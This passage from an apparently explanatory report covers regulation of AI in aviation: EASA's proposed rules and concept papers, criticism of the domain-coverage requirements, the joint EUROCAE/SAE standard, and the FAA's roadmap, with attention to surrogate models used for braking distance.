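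*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work, bases it on Issue 2 of the concept paper, so objectives similar to LM-04 are likely to remain. The plan has four parts: a general framework, generic guidance on how to comply, changes to the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. EASA intends to amend existing regulations, including those on airworthiness and air operations.

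EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA's conference paper lists only the first proposal, so the second had apparently not appeared by early September 2026.

EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The comment period closed on 12 August. In Issue 2, EASA had promised that a later issue would give more detail on tool qualification, which would matter most for surrogates used in design work.

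The underlying law may also change. Nine days after the NPA appeared, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation to simplify how the AI rules take effect.

### Criticism and replies

Public criticism of the NPA has been fairly general. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concerns that compliance could require significant investment, slow development and affect competition, but does not name the critics. EASA does not appear to have published a formal response to the consultation comments.

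Its general position is that the effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system, and that AI must not lower aviation's safety expectations. This partly answers the objection about cost, because a surrogate whose outputs engineers fully check would need less evidence. The position does not specify how much testing a manufacturer needs to do for an onboard surrogate.

De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space see a need for new rules. They write in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* that current regulations and standards do not cover the move from rule-based to data-driven systems.

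Stefani and colleagues criticize EASA for requiring complete coverage of the domain without saying how to demonstrate it. EASA partly concedes this in its concept paper, where it expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgment. It also looked to the MLEAP research project for practical methods. EASA lists the project's budget as €1.475 million, its dates as May 2022 to May 2024, and Airbus Protect as one of the partners.

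### The industry standard and the American approach

EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the SAE version, which they called AS6983, as "forthcoming". The delay matters because EASA expects industry standards to specify details such as how applicants define the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD).

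The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in service. A frozen surrogate belongs to the first group. The FAA plans to proceed step by step, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

The FAA's roadmap sets out principles and plans rather than a list of objectives like EASA's. The FAA works out requirements for particular applications through issue papers, which record how the agency and an applicant will resolve a certification question. A manufacturer could therefore settle the requirements for one braking-distance surrogate before general rules exist, but the next manufacturer might have to negotiate its own.
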